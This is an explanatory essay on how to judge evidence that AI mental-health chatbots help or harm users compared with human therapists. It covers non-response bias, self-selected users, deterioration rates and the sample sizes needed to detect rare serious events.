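The pilot sites also provide unusually good evidence on missing questionnaires, because they collected scores in two ways. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, which gave before-and-after scores for 99% of treated patients in Doncaster and 88% in Newham. They were supposed to fill in the CORE-OM only at the start and end, and 6% in Doncaster and 54% in Newham did both. Researchers could use the session scores to see how patients who hadn't filled in the final CORE-OM had done.

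Patients without complete final forms had done much worse. Across the comparisons in the evaluation, before-and-after effect sizes were on average 1.72 times as large for patients with complete forms. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* (Clark, 2011) reports that in Newham, patients who didn't return the final CORE-OM improved less than half as much as those who did. This is why the national programme adopted session-by-session scores. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that services previously had outcome data on fewer than 40% of patients.

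Even complete records can't show how patients would have done without treatment. The pilot evaluation compared recovery rates with those in earlier studies of people who got little or no therapy. Among patients who had been ill for more than six months, 52% recovered, compared with the 5–20% expected without treatment, so therapy probably helped many of them. For people with more recent problems, recovery rates were no higher than in the earlier studies. Many users probably turn to a chatbot in a bad week, and a high recovery rate among them would also be hard to interpret.

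### If people who feel better are more likely to reply

Suppose 10,000 people use an app that has no effect on them. Their PHQ-9 scores still change, with a mean change of zero and an SD of 5 points. Half of them improve and half get worse, in both cases by an average of 4 points. The table shows what the developer would find if the two halves returned the final questionnaire at different rates.

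| Return rate, improved | Return rate, worse | Forms returned | Share of forms showing improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 4,000 | 75% | 2.0 points |
| 60% | 10% | 3,500 | 86% | 2.8 points |
| 100% | 0% | 5,000 | 100% | 4.0 points |

In the last row, only people who feel better reply, and a useless app seems to have helped everyone by 4 points. The two middle rows are more realistic and show that randomising users between versions doesn't solve the problem. If one version has the return rates in the second row and another has those in the third, the latter will appear better by 0.14 SD. That is nearly five times the smallest difference the developer could detect with 20,000 final scores per version, so the developer would be very confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

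Developers can check for this by comparing the two return rates, here 40% and 35%. They could also pick 500 non-responders at random, offer them payment, and keep contacting them until nearly all have answered. That would estimate the non-responders' average change to within about 0.4 points and be more useful than another 100,000 voluntary replies.

Low return rates are common in follow-up surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people didn't come back. At that return rate, a developer would have to enrol about 54,000 people per version to get 20,000 final scores.

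Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied 1,284 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. After four weeks, users slept better, left home more often and were more satisfied with their lives and relationships, with before-and-after effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.26. But the study had no control group and included only people who filled in both questionnaires. Half of them had used Ash on at least 19 of the first 28 days, so people who gave up after trying it twice are probably almost absent from the results. The Stockholm clinic's depressed patients improved more than Ash's users before they even started treatment, with an effect size of 0.38, though the questionnaires were different. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

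### Patients who choose the AI

Records are also misleading when patients choose their own treatment. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied 244 patients in 11 CBT groups led by human clinicians at five NHS Talking Therapies services. Between sessions, patients could do their exercises with ordinary worksheets or with Limbic Care, an app that ran on GPT-4 at the time. The 150 who chose the app did better on every measure than the 94 who didn't.

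| Measure | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|
| Reliable improvement | 21 percentage points higher |
| Recovery | 25 points higher |
| Reliable recovery | 21 points higher |
| Dropout | 23 points lower |
| Missed sessions | 15 points lower |

The two groups had similar ages and starting scores, and Habicht and colleagues adjusted for the differences in sex and sexual orientation. They had no data on income or motivation, and people who install an app to do therapy homework are probably keener on therapy than people who don't. Patients who never returned after the first session also had little chance to start using the app, and those who hadn't started would count as worksheet users. If patients who stay are 50 percentage points more likely to recover reliably than those who drop out, the difference in dropout alone would account for about half the gap in reliable recovery.

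The share of app users who worked on the materials also fell, from 79% in the first week to 19% in the sixth. Those who completed more exercises did better, but they may have completed more because they were already recovering. The same may be true of the heavy users of Limbic's app in the study by Rollwage and colleagues.

The study supports the claim that patients who chose the app recovered more often, but it doesn't show that the app caused the difference. It also can't show that AI is better than therapists, because every patient had a therapist. The results are a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Habicht and colleagues recommend. A trial wouldn't have needed more patients, since randomly assigning the same 244 people would have given the researchers a better than 90% chance of detecting a real difference of 21 points.

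Some researchers use records of human therapy as the comparison group. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, gave 299 people with anxiety a digital programme made by ieso, a British therapy company that also ran the study. They compared these people with similar patients in NHS records who had been waiting for treatment, had CBT in person or had CBT by typed messages. Average GAD-7 anxiety scores fell by 7.4 points among the 169 participants who used the programme as intended, but by 5.4 among all 299, so the other 130 must have improved by about 2.8 points on average.

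In the analysis of all 299 participants, the programme did better than waiting and was non-inferior to in-person CBT, but it narrowly missed the standard for non-inferiority to typed CBT. Matching is much better than no human comparison, though it can only balance characteristics that appear in the records. The AI also had human help. Clinicians had written most of the content, and participants received an average of 1.6 hours of clinicians' time each, as well as regular calls from research staff.

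### Who controls the data

NHS Digital publishes its results every month, including those that miss the targets. In March 2026, for example, the reliable recovery rate was below the 50% target. An AI company decides what to publish. If it compares 20 pairs of equally good versions, it should expect about one significant difference by chance, and outsiders may hear only about that one. The company could prevent suspicion of selective reporting by registering each comparison in advance and reporting all of them.

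Other researchers often can't check the results, for both good and bad reasons. Habicht and colleagues were not allowed to share their clinical data, and six of the seven researchers had financial ties to Limbic. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. OpenAI's own software produced that figure from conversations nobody else can read. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

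Releasing the conversations would be worse, because people tell chatbots about affairs, abuse and crimes, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Diel and colleagues point out that American health privacy rules don't automatically cover chatbots, even those marketed for mental health. As a compromise, independent researchers could write the analysis and run it on the company's computers, so that they see only the totals. They would still have to trust that the company had given them all the records.

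### How often therapy makes people worse

Some people can get worse even when the average improves. Researchers usually count reliable deterioration, which is a rise in symptoms at least as large as the fall required for reliable improvement. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* cites a rate of 8.2% among more than 6,000 American therapy patients. It also cites a survey of over 14,000 NHS patients in which just over 5% reported lasting bad effects.

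The measured rate of deterioration depends heavily on the method. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing* describes an evaluation of Australia's public therapy scheme, in which estimates from five studies ranged from zero to 40%. The largest study covered 86,121 courses of treatment and found that 10–20% of clients got worse, but it counted any decline of more than about 0.3 SD as getting worse. Clients with mild problems got worse most often. They have the most room to get worse, and regression to the mean would also tend to worsen their scores.

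A control group makes these figures much easier to interpret. In the trials covered by *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, 6% of the young people in therapy reliably deteriorated, compared with 13% of those in control groups. A reply, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, estimated from the same data how many had really got worse by any amount: 19% with therapy and 36% in the control groups. The reply's estimates are about three times as high, but by either method deterioration was about half as common with therapy.

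Software can also reduce deterioration. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* found that people using self-guided programmes had 38% lower odds of deterioration than controls. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found a deterioration rate of 6.7% among users of mental health apps, not significantly different from the rate in control groups.

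Questionnaires miss some harms, such as a suicide attempt by someone who then leaves the study. Trials are supposed to record these as adverse events, whether or not the treatment caused them, but therapy trials often fail to. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* examined 82 trials that a British public funder supported between 1995 and 2013. None of the trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report. The app review found that only 55 of 171 trials reported on adverse events. Showing that an AI is safer than therapists would therefore require new data on harms from both.

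### Events too rare for ordinary trials

Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to 106 people and none of them has a serious adverse event. If the true rate of such events is *p*, the chance that *n* people all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual standard, the highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so if none of *n* users has a serious event, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 106 users, that rate is about 2.8%, or about 28,000 serious events among a million users. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 users with no serious events.

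People in distress sometimes attempt suicide whatever help they get, so researchers have to compare rates, and this takes far more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 used above. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 people per group. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

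A large AI company could randomise that many users between two versions. But a comparison with therapists would need 235,000 people in human therapy, about a third of everyone who completes a course with NHS Talking Therapies in a year. Nobody is likely to run such a trial with therapists, so evidence on the rarest harms will probably have to come from records, which are subject to self-selection.

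The records would also have to include events such as hospital admissions and deaths. When someone stops opening an app, the developer can't tell whether she has recovered, lost interest or died. Researchers could identify the deaths and hospital admissions by linking users to hospital and death records, but they would need to know who the users are, which conflicts with keeping the conversations anonymous.

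### What is known about harm from chatbots

In August 2026, Diel and colleagues published a review of 119 articles on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. They identified many possible harms, including bad advice in a crisis, emotional dependence and support for delusions, but concluded that it remains unclear how often most of them occur and how much they affect users.

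The kinds of study they found help explain this. Of 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages. Those tests show that models can reply badly, but a real user might ignore a bad reply. Six of the seven articles on chatbots and psychosis were purely theoretical. Research on dependence includes more data from users, but most of the questionnaires are adapted from ones for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical diagnoses. One study classed 76% of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent, but that figure may be due more to the questionnaire than to actual dependence.

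The direction of causation is also uncertain. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Their review deliberately left out benefits and didn't assess the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

News reports can't supply the missing rates either. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. The articles focused on suicides and hospital admissions, and often blamed the chatbot despite limited evidence. Such cases are a reason to investigate, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people used the chatbot and how many similar crises would have happened without it. The same limits apply to a study of 54,000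 Danish psychiatric patients, which OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) summarises as evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions and suicidal thoughts. A rate would have to be based on the number of those patients who used chatbots, not on all 54,000.

### A better average with a worse tail

An AI could help people more than therapists do on average and still harm more of them. Suppose therapists' clients improve by an average of 6 points on the PHQ-9, with an SD of 6, and the AI's clients improve by 7.2 points, with an SD of 8. The AI's average is better by 0.2 of the therapists' SD. But if the changes follow a bell curve, about 4.9% of the AI's clients get worse by at least 6 points, compared with 2.3% of the therapists' clients. A trial with about 800 final scores per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference,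 so researchers can test for both a better average and this kind of harm in one trial.

Rare disasters hardly affect the average. If 100 people in a million each got worse by 27 points, the full range of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, the average would change by 0.0027 points. Someone who dies doesn't fill in the final questionnaire, so the death might not affect the average at all. Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users of the chatbot Ash whether they had special abilities that others lack, to check whether it was inflating their view of themselves. The average answer didn't change, which is reassuring about most users, but a few could still have become delusional.

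Whether such an AI counts as superhuman depends partly on how we weigh these harms against the benefits. Suppose it adds 90,000 recoveries per million clients, as a therapist one standard deviation above average would, but doubles the rate of serious events from 1 to 2 in 10,000. That is 900 extra recoveries for each extra serious event. Many depressed people would accept that risk if someone told them about it, as patients accept drugs with rare dangerous side effects. Others would reasonably refuse, and outcome scores can't prove them wrong. We could accurately call the AI superhuman at producing recoveries, but calling it a better therapist without mentioning the extra harm would be misleading.

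It also matters who is harmed. If most of the extra events happen to people with a history of psychosis, a service could send them to human therapists and offer the AI to everyone else. The AI might then be better than therapists on both counts for the clients it treats. But the service would have to recognise the people at risk before they started talking to the AI, and some of them won't have a diagnosis yet.
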